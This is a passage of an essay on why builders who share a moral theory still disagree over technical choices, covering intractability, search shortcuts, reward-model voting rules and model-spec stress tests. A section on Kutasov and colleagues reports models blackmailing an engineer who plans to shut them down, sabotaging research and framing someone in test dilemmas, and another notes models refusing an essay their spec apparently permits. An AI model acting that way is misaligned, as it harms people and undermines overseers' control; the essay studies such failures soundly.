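These results rest on several assumptions. The program has to find the best plan, and the analysis covers the worst case. A problem counts as tractable only if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many results also assume P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. Roughly, it means that some problems have no fast solution even though a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions partly because anyone who accepts an approximation must decide how close is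 close enough. If the best plan is worth 100 and the program finds one worth 50, the usual statement of the theory doesn't specify whether 50 is good enough.

Other researchers proved most of the results that Stenseke collects. For example, calculating exact probabilities in a large network of causes and effects is intractable in general, and so is approximating them. Another result concerns how to divide babysitters' attention in a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where an unwatched child may start some mischief. No fast method can come close to the best division in every such case.

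Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if a perfect machine must find the best action in every possible case, but it doesn't apply to a small case, such as a dispatcher choosing which of two accidents to send one team to. In the later thesis, Stenseke advises readers to take the theoretical results "with a pinch of salt", because machine learning often works well in practice without a guarantee.

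Duty-based tests appear easier to compute than utilitarian ones. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended moral tests from single actions to whole plans and studied how hard the tests are to compute. The definitions in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) show why the difficulty varies. A plan passes the duty-based test if none of its actions is bad in itself, so the program only has to check each action in the plan. It passes the utilitarian test if it ends in a state at least as good as every other state the machine could have reached, of which there may be billions. According to Stenseke, a 2020 study by Lindner's group found that the time needed for the duty-based test grows in proportion to the length of the plan, while the utilitarian test is intractable under standard assumptions.

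However, the duty-based test is fast because someone has already labelled every action as bad or not. Stenseke similarly argues that laws seem simple to follow partly because courts interpret them.

### Stopping the search early

The most common shortcut is to look only a few steps ahead. Suppose action A gains 5 now and loses 10 at step four, while action B gains 1 and has no later effects. A program that looks three steps ahead would rate A higher, even though B has the better total.

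Three steps: A = 5, B = 1

Four steps: A = 5 − 10 = −5, B = 1

A search three steps deep picks A, and a search four steps deep picks B. A builder who stops at three to save time still cares about what happens at step four. B is better even with discounting, as long as the discount factor is above about 0.74 per step, so builders who favour 0.9 and builders who favour 0.99 would both regard A as a mistake.

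A deeper search isn't always more accurate. If A also gains 12 at step six, its true total is 7, so A is the better action. The three-step search picks A by luck, while the four-step search wrongly picks B. Chess programs reduce such errors by adding an estimate of how good the final position is. If actions like A usually lose about 6 later on in past records, a three-step search that includes this estimate scores A at −1 and picks B in the original case. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the records.

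### Samples, rules and good-enough plans

A program can also simulate a random sample of possible futures and average the results. Suppose option C usually saves one more life than option D but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 5,000 people. On average, C is about four lives worse. If the program simulates C 100 times, there is a 90% chance that the disaster never occurs in the sample, and the program will choose C. If the disaster occurs once, the program will estimate its probability at one in 100, which is ten times too high. Builders can simulate disasters more often than they really occur and give each one less weight in the average to compensate, but this works only for disasters that somebody has thought of. Stenseke mentions a fast method for approximating probabilities in a network of causes, but its guarantee excludes networks with probabilities close to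 zero, such as the chance that a car's brakes fail.

Rules of thumb require no forecasting. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that dozens of diabetics may need. With little time to calculate, it forecasts that the blockade will last and saves the insulin. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. A robot with the rule "fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger" would have saved the patient without any forecast.

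The example supports the rule less than it seems to. If 24 diabetics would die without the insulin, a 10% chance that the blockade lasts means 2.4 expected deaths, compared with the death of one patient. A utilitarian should save the patient only if that chance is below about 4%, so it isn't enough that the blockade will "probably" end. Szabo and Modgil also accept that rules fail in situations their makers did not foresee, such as when a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. They propose giving utilitarianism less weight against other theories when the forecasts it relies on are unreliable. A committed utilitarian would instead improve the forecast or adopt a better rule.

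Another shortcut is to stop at the first plan that is good enough. Suppose the dispatcher accepts any plan expected to save at least 1.2 lives, and a call comes in from a third accident, where the team would save 1.8 people on average. The team will go to Accident 2 or Accident 3, depending on which the program examines first. If the program always starts with calls from the city centre, people in outlying villages will keep losing out.

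Some consequentialists think that morality requires only satisfactory results, and their program could contain the same threshold. If computing became free and instant, a builder who was using the threshold as a shortcut would remove it, while one who thinks satisfactory results are enough would keep it.

### Which errors to accept

Builders have reason to disagree when computing time is limited and reducing one error means accepting another. Some changes make the program more accurate without making it worse at anything else, such as a search that skips duplicate plans or a correction to a forecast that is always too optimistic. Everyone who wants to maximise welfare would welcome these changes.

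Suppose a rescue service can use its computers in two ways. With setting X, it models floods carefully and everyday calls roughly, and loses 20 lives a year. With setting Y, it models everyday calls carefully and ignores floods, and loses 10 lives a year plus 500 whenever there is a flood. If floods come once in 50 years, both settings lose an average of 20 lives a year. If they come once in 40 years, Y loses an average of 22.5 lives a year, and if they come once in 60, it loses 18.3. Few services have records long enough to tell these rates apart. A builder who accepts pure risk aversion might also prefer X even when Y loses slightly fewer lives on average.

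The errors may also affect some people more often than others. Suppose speech software understands 900 of every 1,000 callers well, and the dispatcher makes the wrong decision for 5% of them. It understands the other 100 badly, perhaps because of their accents or disabilities, and the dispatcher makes the wrong decision for 30% of them. The engineers have time for only one improvement.

| Improvement | Errors among the 900 | Errors among the 100 | Total |
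|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Better model of the 900 | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Better model of the 100 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

If every error does equal harm, a utilitarian would improve the model of the 900, while a follower of Rawls would probably improve the model of the 100, whose prospects are worse. But the estimates for the 100 are the least reliable, because the software models them badly. If improving the model of the 100 prevented 20 errors instead of 15, it would be the better choice on both views. A utilitarian therefore has some reason to distrust a calculation that keeps putting the same people last.

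With reliable figures, "maximise total welfare" would settle both cases. Without them, people who follow that principle have to decide which errors to risk, and getting the figures could require the calculation they are trying to avoid.

### Breadth and depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, propose a general way to think about such limits. A program's moral breadth is the number of beings, or groups of beings, that it represents separately, plus the number of relationships between them. Its moral depth is how many steps ahead it calculates. In their simplest model, the cost of a decision is:

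cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are constants. If α and β are 1, p is 2 and the budget is 1,000, the program can consider four people who all affect one another and look nine steps ahead. With 13 such people, it can look only three steps ahead. The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare different plans. With ten actions at each step, there are a million times more plans at nine steps than at three, so looking further ahead may take far more computation than the formula implies.

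Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both limits with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment that spreads. The table gives the total welfare score for each choice, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
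|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people and misses the resentment that later spreads through the connector. A program that groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks, because it must treat everyone in a group alike. Two programs with identical values can therefore choose different actions because one looks further ahead or groups people more finely. The researchers chose the numbers that govern resentment, so we can't infer from the example how often real moderators face such reversals.

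Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited resources. Act utilitarians consider many beings and add up their welfare. Contractualists, who ask whether they could justify an action to each person it affects, consider fewer people in more depth. Deontologists save effort by ruling out some actions in advance, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits that need no calculation at the time.

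Followers of these theories could object that this changes their theories instead of implementing them. The framework measures every strategy by how far it falls short of one ideal, the largest discounted sum of welfare. A Kantian doesn't refuse to lie in order to save computing time, and would still refuse with a faster computer. Limited resources also can't explain every disagreement, since a utilitarian and a follower of Rawls can disagree even when the sums are easy to calculate.

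Kanwal and colleagues describe their versions of the theories as caricatures, accept that people can also disagree about what welfare is, and say they do not argue for any particular values. But the objection still applies to their claim that the theories are strategies rather than rivals. The framework suits utilitarians much better, since most of them already separate the standard of rightness from the procedure for meeting it.

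### Approximating an agreement

A builder can also keep a different theory fixed and vary only the shortcuts. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agreement people would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. An AI system could approximate that agreement by simulating the bargaining or, with less computation, by following a rule that came out of earlier bargains. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring mutual benefit by multiplying everyone's gains together, and choosing the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses.

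Suppose two neighbours share a garden. A simulated bargain would give them gains of 4 each, for a product of 16, with a penalty of 3 for computation. A stored rule would give them gains of 7 and 2, for a product of 14, with a penalty of 0.5. After subtracting the penalties, the rule scores 13.5 and the simulation scores 13. But if the builder measures gains and penalties in units half the size, each gain and penalty doubles. The products become 64 and 56, the penalties become 6 and 1, and the simulation now scores higher, at 58 to 55.

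Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise. A builder could remove the dependence on units by subtracting the cost from the neighbours' gains before multiplying them, but would then have to decide how much of the cost each neighbour bears.

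## Systems that learn values from people or from written principles

The builders in the earlier examples mostly wrote a formula or a list of rules for their program to follow. Developers of large language models such as ChatGPT or Claude instead train a model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it towards the behaviour they want. One method is to show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind of answer people choose. Another is to write a document describing good behaviour and train the model to act on it. Many developers combine the two.

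Systems that learn values from people or from written principles do not implement a moral theory. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes machine ethics from AI alignment. Alignment researchers try to make machines behave as people intend, and they usually take values from human consensus instead of ethical theories. The paper mentions Delphi, a model that predicts Americans' moral judgements. Delphi's creators said they relied on Rawls, and critics objected that they had left out what justice requires.

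A company's staff might agree that their chatbot should give the answers that do its users the most good in total, or that it should follow a particular document, but they would still have to choose how to train it.

### Whose views, and how to measure them

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the work of learning ethics from people into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these decisions to the machine, because a program that asked people who should have a say would first need to know whom to ask. The same problem arose with women's suffrage in the United States, where women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

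A driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers gives no standing to anyone else, including people harmed by the extra pollution. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. Children are a harder case, because a utilitarian who counts a child's welfare in full still has to decide whether the child or a parent can better report it. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections leave them out. Someone also has to speak for future generations.

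The way a system measures values can change what it learns, even from one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and the designers of either car could claim to have found her real view. A review of 41 studies found that people discount the future at rates from −6% to infinity, and much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates. At −6% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for almost twice as much as the same benefit now, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Two builders who disagree about discounting therefore can't settle it just by asking the public.

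People may also try to influence what a machine learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, who quickly taught it to be obscene. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) warns that someone could manipulate a whole society's values to bias the systems that learn from them.

### The voting rule in a reward model

Developers who use comparisons usually train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, r. They adjust the scores until the gaps between them match how often people prefer one answer to another, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

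chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A is one point ahead. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

The formula makes sense if everybody has the same underlying opinion and sometimes makes mistakes. When people want different things, the reward model still gives each answer only one score, so the training has to combine their views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and the one with the best average rank wins. Here, an answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the answers.

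Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average win rate predicted by the formula equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win rates rank the answers the same way. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real systems follow Borda count only approximately.

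Training a chatbot on users' comparisons can be a poor way to maximise total welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 unit of welfare each by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average effect is (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

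Siththaranjan and colleagues found a case where the reward model gets the order of the answers wrong even though the majority is right about every pair. The table shows how much three groups of people value three answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
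| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, and A has by far the highest average utility. But B gets the highest score because 90% of people prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

Comparisons don't record how much people care, so no training method can recover this from them. Suppose half the users gain 3 units of utility from a change and half lose 1, for an average effect of +1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly when asked whether they prefer the change, so a method that uses only their answers must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Developers could ask for numerical ratings instead, and training on accurate ratings would recover the average utility. But they would then have to decide whether someone who rates everything highly has more at stake, the same problem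 that arises in rescaling utilities.

Borda count and average utility agree when people's differences are the same kind of random noise for every answer, as they might be on a question about arithmetic. Borda count also tends to give extreme preferences less weight, which Siththaranjan and colleagues think could be good or bad. This hurts the students who need the grant but offers some protection against a small group with very strong and dangerous wishes. Two utilitarians could disagree about which problem is more common among a chatbot's users.

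### How preparing the data can change the winner

Some choices that decide which answer wins look like routine data processing. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as noise. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the example above, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A now comes first. That happens to be the answer a utilitarian would want, but the same step would not help the students who need the grant.

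How often an answer appears in the data also matters. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and Borda count treats each wording as a separate candidate. Suppose the sample contains extra wordings of B, and people have no overall preference among B's wordings.

| Wordings of B | Borda count of A | Borda count of each B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
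| 3 | 0.580 | 0.560 |

With three wordings, A overtakes B although nobody has changed their mind. Developers can delete exact copies, but they have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one.

Developers also choose how strongly to train the chatbot towards high scores. In the idealised version of the usual method, the chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(β × score), so a larger β favours high-scoring answers more strongly. Suppose the chatbot can give only two answers, is equally likely to give either before this training, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 10, it gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with β at 50, more than 99% of the time. At the higher setting, an answer preferred by only a narrow majority of the people who compared the two becomes almost the only one users see.

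Nash learning from human feedback, one of several proposed alternatives, looks for a way of responding that no other would beat in direct comparisons, instead of giving each answer a single score. According to Halpern and colleagues, it achieves the best possible guarantees about welfare. The problem of the two evenly split populations remains, though, because this method also uses only the comparisons.

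Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They trained models on a mixture of comparisons, some made for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method preferred it 32% of the time when it used the average of the range, but only 13% when it used a score near the bottom. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. Most of the benefit came from scoring answers cautiously, so developers who adopt this method also have to decide how cautious to be.

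### Whether a vote can replace a moral theory

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The results on Borda count support this argument. Developers who train on conflicting comparisons already run a kind of election, and theorists have studied how different voting rules behave for decades. Conitzer and colleagues emphasise rules that resist duplicate options and dishonest voting, and rules that ignore who cast which vote.

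Borda count is vulnerable to dishonest voting as well as to duplicates. If the 60% of people who like A best falsely ranked B last, B's count would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and A would win. This is worth knowing before choosing a rule, whether or not one accepts Conitzer and colleagues' general position.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik reply that voting doesn't let developers avoid moral choices. Somebody has to decide who votes, how to record their views and which rule to use, and each decision needs a moral justification. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable demands. Even treating all votes equally is questionable, since a doctor's opinion on which patient to treat first may deserve extra weight. Amartya Sen argued that some matters should be left to the individual. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong, for example, may want their own phone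 to block nude pictures whatever most people think.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let others challenge them, and social choice theory is a good tool for stating assumptions precisely. Their reply is strongest against designers who turn to public opinion to avoid thinking about ethics, a motive that Seth Baum also criticises. It doesn't show that programming a theory directly would be better, because designers would still have to decide, for example, whether to count future generations.

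Developers can choose between the voting rules more easily if they already share an aim, since they can judge the rules by it. If they want to maximise total welfare, the Pell Grant example is evidence against relying on Borda count. Borda count suits developers quite well if they want answers that few people strongly dislike, though its critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

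### Testing a written specification

Written principles seem to avoid these problems because developers can state what they want. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in such documents. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

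The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, then had Claude 4 Opus rate how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The companies also have different aims, so differing interpretations of a document don't explain all of the divergence.

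Five of the models came from OpenAI and shared its model spec, which makes them a better test. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 graded the five models' answers against the April 2025 version of the spec. Since o3 was also one of the five, it graded its own answers too. An answer failed if most graders thought that it broke the spec or that it was unclear whether it did.

| Requests | All five answers pass | All five fail |
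|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

We would expect some of the fall in the first column, because a varied set of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The rise in the second column is more informative, because if five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the document.

Zhang and colleagues found principles that conflict. The spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with dangerous activities, so when a user asks for risky information that a researcher might need, answering can break one principle and refusing can break the other. Other principles are vague, such as the requirement to be objective. Two models gave opposite advice about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and both failed this requirement, though each gave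 reasonable arguments. The spec also lacks detail in places. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative, but the graders passed them all.

The graders often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of graders agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of the answers and the other two graders each objected to about 36%, so pairs would have agreed on a little over half by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the grades. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five answers failed on 9.7% by majority vote, and on 49.4% if one grader's objection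 was enough.

A model spec isn't a moral theory. OpenAI's mixes ethics with instructions about financial advice and limits on what users may ask for, so disagreement about it is not disagreement about utilitarianism or Kant. A theory with a single principle also avoids the conflicts that can arise between principles in a long list. But a short theory is likely to be vaguer and less detailed. If three capable models can't agree whether an answer fits a detailed document with worked examples, they probably wouldn't agree much more often on whether it fits "maximise total welfare".

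### Unclear documents and failed training

When a model trained on a document of written principles misbehaves, its developers need to know whether the document is unclear or the training didn't work. More training won't settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and if the model doesn't follow the existing wording, making it clearer won't help.

Disagreement between graders is a sign that the written principles are unclear. In one case, a parent asked for a science course that would leave out evolution and climate change but still prepare children for college, and the model wrote one. One grader found no false statements and passed it, while another thought the omissions broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from carelessness.

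Other cases look like failures of training. An undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with an instruction not to have an agenda.

Models that agree with each other can still depart from their spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals broke the spec's principle that models should present views from anywhere in the range of opinion. They point to a similar example in the spec, in which the model helps a tobacco company. A defender of the refusals could cite the principle of factual accuracy. The developers would have to decide which principle takes priority before they could tell whether the training had failed.

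### Different training towards the same ideals

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, come closer to isolating the effect of training, because they kept Anthropic's ideals the same and varied the training method. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas. In one, it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds emails revealing his affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's constitution doesn't discuss these dilemmas directly, but nobody at the company thinks it permits blackmail, so misbehaviour here is a failure of training.

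The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | 1% |
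| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet training on the advice worked as well as about 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test's, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

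The details of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted an answer to each user, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about situations like the test. They suspect that the original model had relied on what it learned from science fiction about how an AI behaves. They found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

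One useful change had no moral content. The researchers took conversations in which users made harmful requests, varied the background instructions and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Training on both the original and altered conversations made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster. An engineer could easily have left out the tool descriptions to save space, without realising that this would affect the model's tendency to blackmail.

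These results should reduce disagreement among people who share Anthropic's ideals. Before the experiments, a developer could reasonably have thought that training on examples of refusing blackmail was the best way to prevent it, but that view is now much harder to defend, at least for models like these. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models at one company, and they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what it believes itself. Developers who agree on every sentence of the constitution may therefore still disagree about whether a model that passes these tests has learned it.

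## Whether these disagreements are moral and whether they are reasonable

Better tests might show whether a model has learned its constitution, which would leave developers with less to argue about. It is harder to imagine a test that would settle whether a follower of Rawls should be fair to people's chances or to their final results. Disputes like this one support the thesis that people who accept the same moral theory and the same facts can reasonably disagree about a technical choice that affects people in morally important ways.

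"The same facts" could mean the same evidence, which gives a weaker version of the thesis, or all the relevant facts, which gives a stronger one. The builders who argued about night rescues had the same forty records, but neither knew the true rate of success. If they learned that rate from a thousand more records, their argument would probably end.

A disagreement can have high stakes without being moral. If two engineers disagree about whether a bolt will hold up a footbridge, people may die if the wrong one prevails, but the disagreement is about a physical fact. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of disagreement. If Alice thinks a cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, they disagree about a descriptive fact and need evidence. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, they have different preferences and need a compromise.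 If Emma thinks they ought to give their holiday money to charity and Fred thinks they have no such duty, they disagree morally. Robinson finds moral disagreement the hardest to handle, because it isn't obvious whether to look for the truth, find a compromise or apply a moral theory.

The argument about night rescues resembles Alice and Bob's. If the stronger version of the thesis is true, some arguments about technical choices resemble Emma and Fred's, even when the people arguing share a moral theory.

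### Whether a complete theory would leave anything to decide

A critic could reply that builders who still disagree when they know all the facts never shared a theory. One wants to maximise life-years and the other wants to maximise lives, and the phrase "maximise total welfare" only hid the difference.

This is sometimes true, and a complete theory would leave much less to argue about. Suppose some utilitarians specified exactly what welfare is and how to measure it in every creature, and agreed that the right act is the one that actually produces the most welfare. One of any two programs would then lead to more welfare, or they would tie, so utilitarians who knew all the facts could not disagree about which was better. The stronger version of the thesis would be false for these utilitarians. The weaker version would still be true, because without all the facts they would have to guess what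 each program would lead to.

Nobody has stated utilitarianism this completely. A complete statement would need weights for comparing a migraine with an evening with friends, and a dog's pain with a person's. It would also have to rank populations of different sizes, and Stenseke cites proofs that every such ranking that meets a few reasonable conditions has some unwelcome result. For example, a ranking may imply that adding people whose lives are bad is sometimes better than adding people whose lives are good. Peter Eckersley has argued that these proofs also apply to the objectives of machine learning systems. Anyone who completes the theory must therefore decide which unwelcome result to accept, and utilitarians who understand the proofs disagree about that.

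A complete duty-based theory would be even longer, because what a machine can do for people depends on its body, its computing power and its surroundings. Stenseke contrasts a chatbot, which can only exchange text, with a robot in a classroom full of children and a car that has a fraction of a second to react. A theory that settled every technical choice for all three would consist mostly of engineering instructions specific to each machine.

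Some people hope to avoid the problem by agreeing on a general principle. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that AI systems should choose actions by their expected consequences, whatever we think about human ethics. Robinson replies that even if everyone accepted this, they probably wouldn't agree on which version of consequentialism was right.

If a "theory" means a full specification, people who disagree about any moral detail hold different theories, and the stronger version of the thesis is false by definition. But then almost nobody would share a theory. Bentham and Mill, for example, would hold different theories because Mill thought some pleasures were higher than others. The builders would also still have to choose a program, and calling their disagreement theoretical would not help them choose.

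### Errors and engineering

Another critic might say that engineers can find the best setting by testing, as they do for brakes. The usual reply comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

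Carl Hempel later named the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take this risk throughout their work, not just when they accept a conclusion. In a study of whether dioxins give rats cancer, for example, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms may lead to needless regulation, while missed effects may leave people exposed to a poison. Researchers often use the significance level set by tradition or their software without weighing these harms. They can reduce both errors at once only by improving the experiment, such as by using more animals.

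Builders of machine learning systems face the same trade-off. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, gives the example of a program that recognises human shapes. We would tolerate more mistakes if it switched on an office light than if it helped a car avoid pedestrians. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, adds that the data don't determine how much each kind of error should count in training, so the modellers have to decide.

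Suppose a rescue service is choosing between two models that pick out real emergencies among 10,000 calls. Each missed emergency results in an average of 0.5 deaths. A false alarm can also cause harm, because the team is away when someone else needs it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 200 | 50 |
| Lives lost if a false alarm costs 0.02 | 9 | 11 |
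| Lives lost if a false alarm costs 0.05 | 15 | 12.5 |

Model A is better if a false alarm does less harm than the loss of about 0.033 lives, and Model B is better if it does more. An engineer who picks the model with fewer total errors will pick B, and will have treated a false alarm as just as bad as a missed emergency, perhaps without noticing.

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument in 1956. In his example, which Karaca retells, a doctor wants to give a polio vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. The evidence that the vaccine is free of live virus may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. Jeffrey thought a scientist should therefore report only a probability and let the doctor and the vet weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability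 is 95%. Jeffrey denied that reporting a probability is the same as accepting a hypothesis about it, and philosophers still argue about this.

Engineers can partly follow Jeffrey's advice. If their model gives a 6% chance that a call is a real emergency, a service that puts the cost of a false alarm at 0.02 lives should send a team, because its threshold is about 3.8%, while one that puts it at 0.05 lives should not, because its threshold is about 9.1%. The engineers don't have to choose between these costs, but they still have to decide which callers the model should be most accurate about, because a model of limited size can't be equally accurate about every call. Douglas made a similar point about scientists, who take risks early in their work that the public never hears about.

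This argument proves less than it may seem to. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls technical choices value-laden because they promote features that the builders think desirable, which could include efficient use of computing resources. In this broad sense, every choice is value-laden, including many that harm nobody. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks that some arguments that algorithms are value-laden are too hasty, because designers often choose a method only for its accuracy. Sterkenburg nevertheless concludes that other values inevitably enter in practice. One of Johnson's examples shows how hard these values can be to spot. Trials of a sleeping drug ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms, and women ended up taking doses that were too high. Using one model of the body for everyone may have looked like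 a harmless preference for simplicity.

Another limit of the argument from inductive risk is that builders who share a theory have already made many of the value judgements Rudner had in mind. If they want to save as many lives as possible, they know how to compare missed emergencies with false alarms and need only find out how many deaths a false alarm causes. The argument therefore refutes the claim that engineering is free of values, but it doesn't show that people with the same values will disagree.

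More data would end some of their disagreements, though not always soon. Even with a thousand years of records, the service deciding how carefully to model floods would confuse a rate of once in 40 years with once in 60 about 18% of the time. Faster computers would end arguments about how many steps ahead to search. But a follower of Rawls could not learn from more data or faster computers how badly off someone must be to count among the worst off.

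### What could settle each choice

The theory settles some of the choices in the earlier examples, facts would settle others, and the rest would remain open even if the builders knew all the facts.

| Choice | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A utilitarian divides expected survivors by everyone in need, or only by those at one accident | The theory |
| A utilitarian rescue vehicle counts John's death, or stops its forecast once Sheila is on board | The theory |
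| Rescues at night succeed 30% or 50% of the time | Facts |
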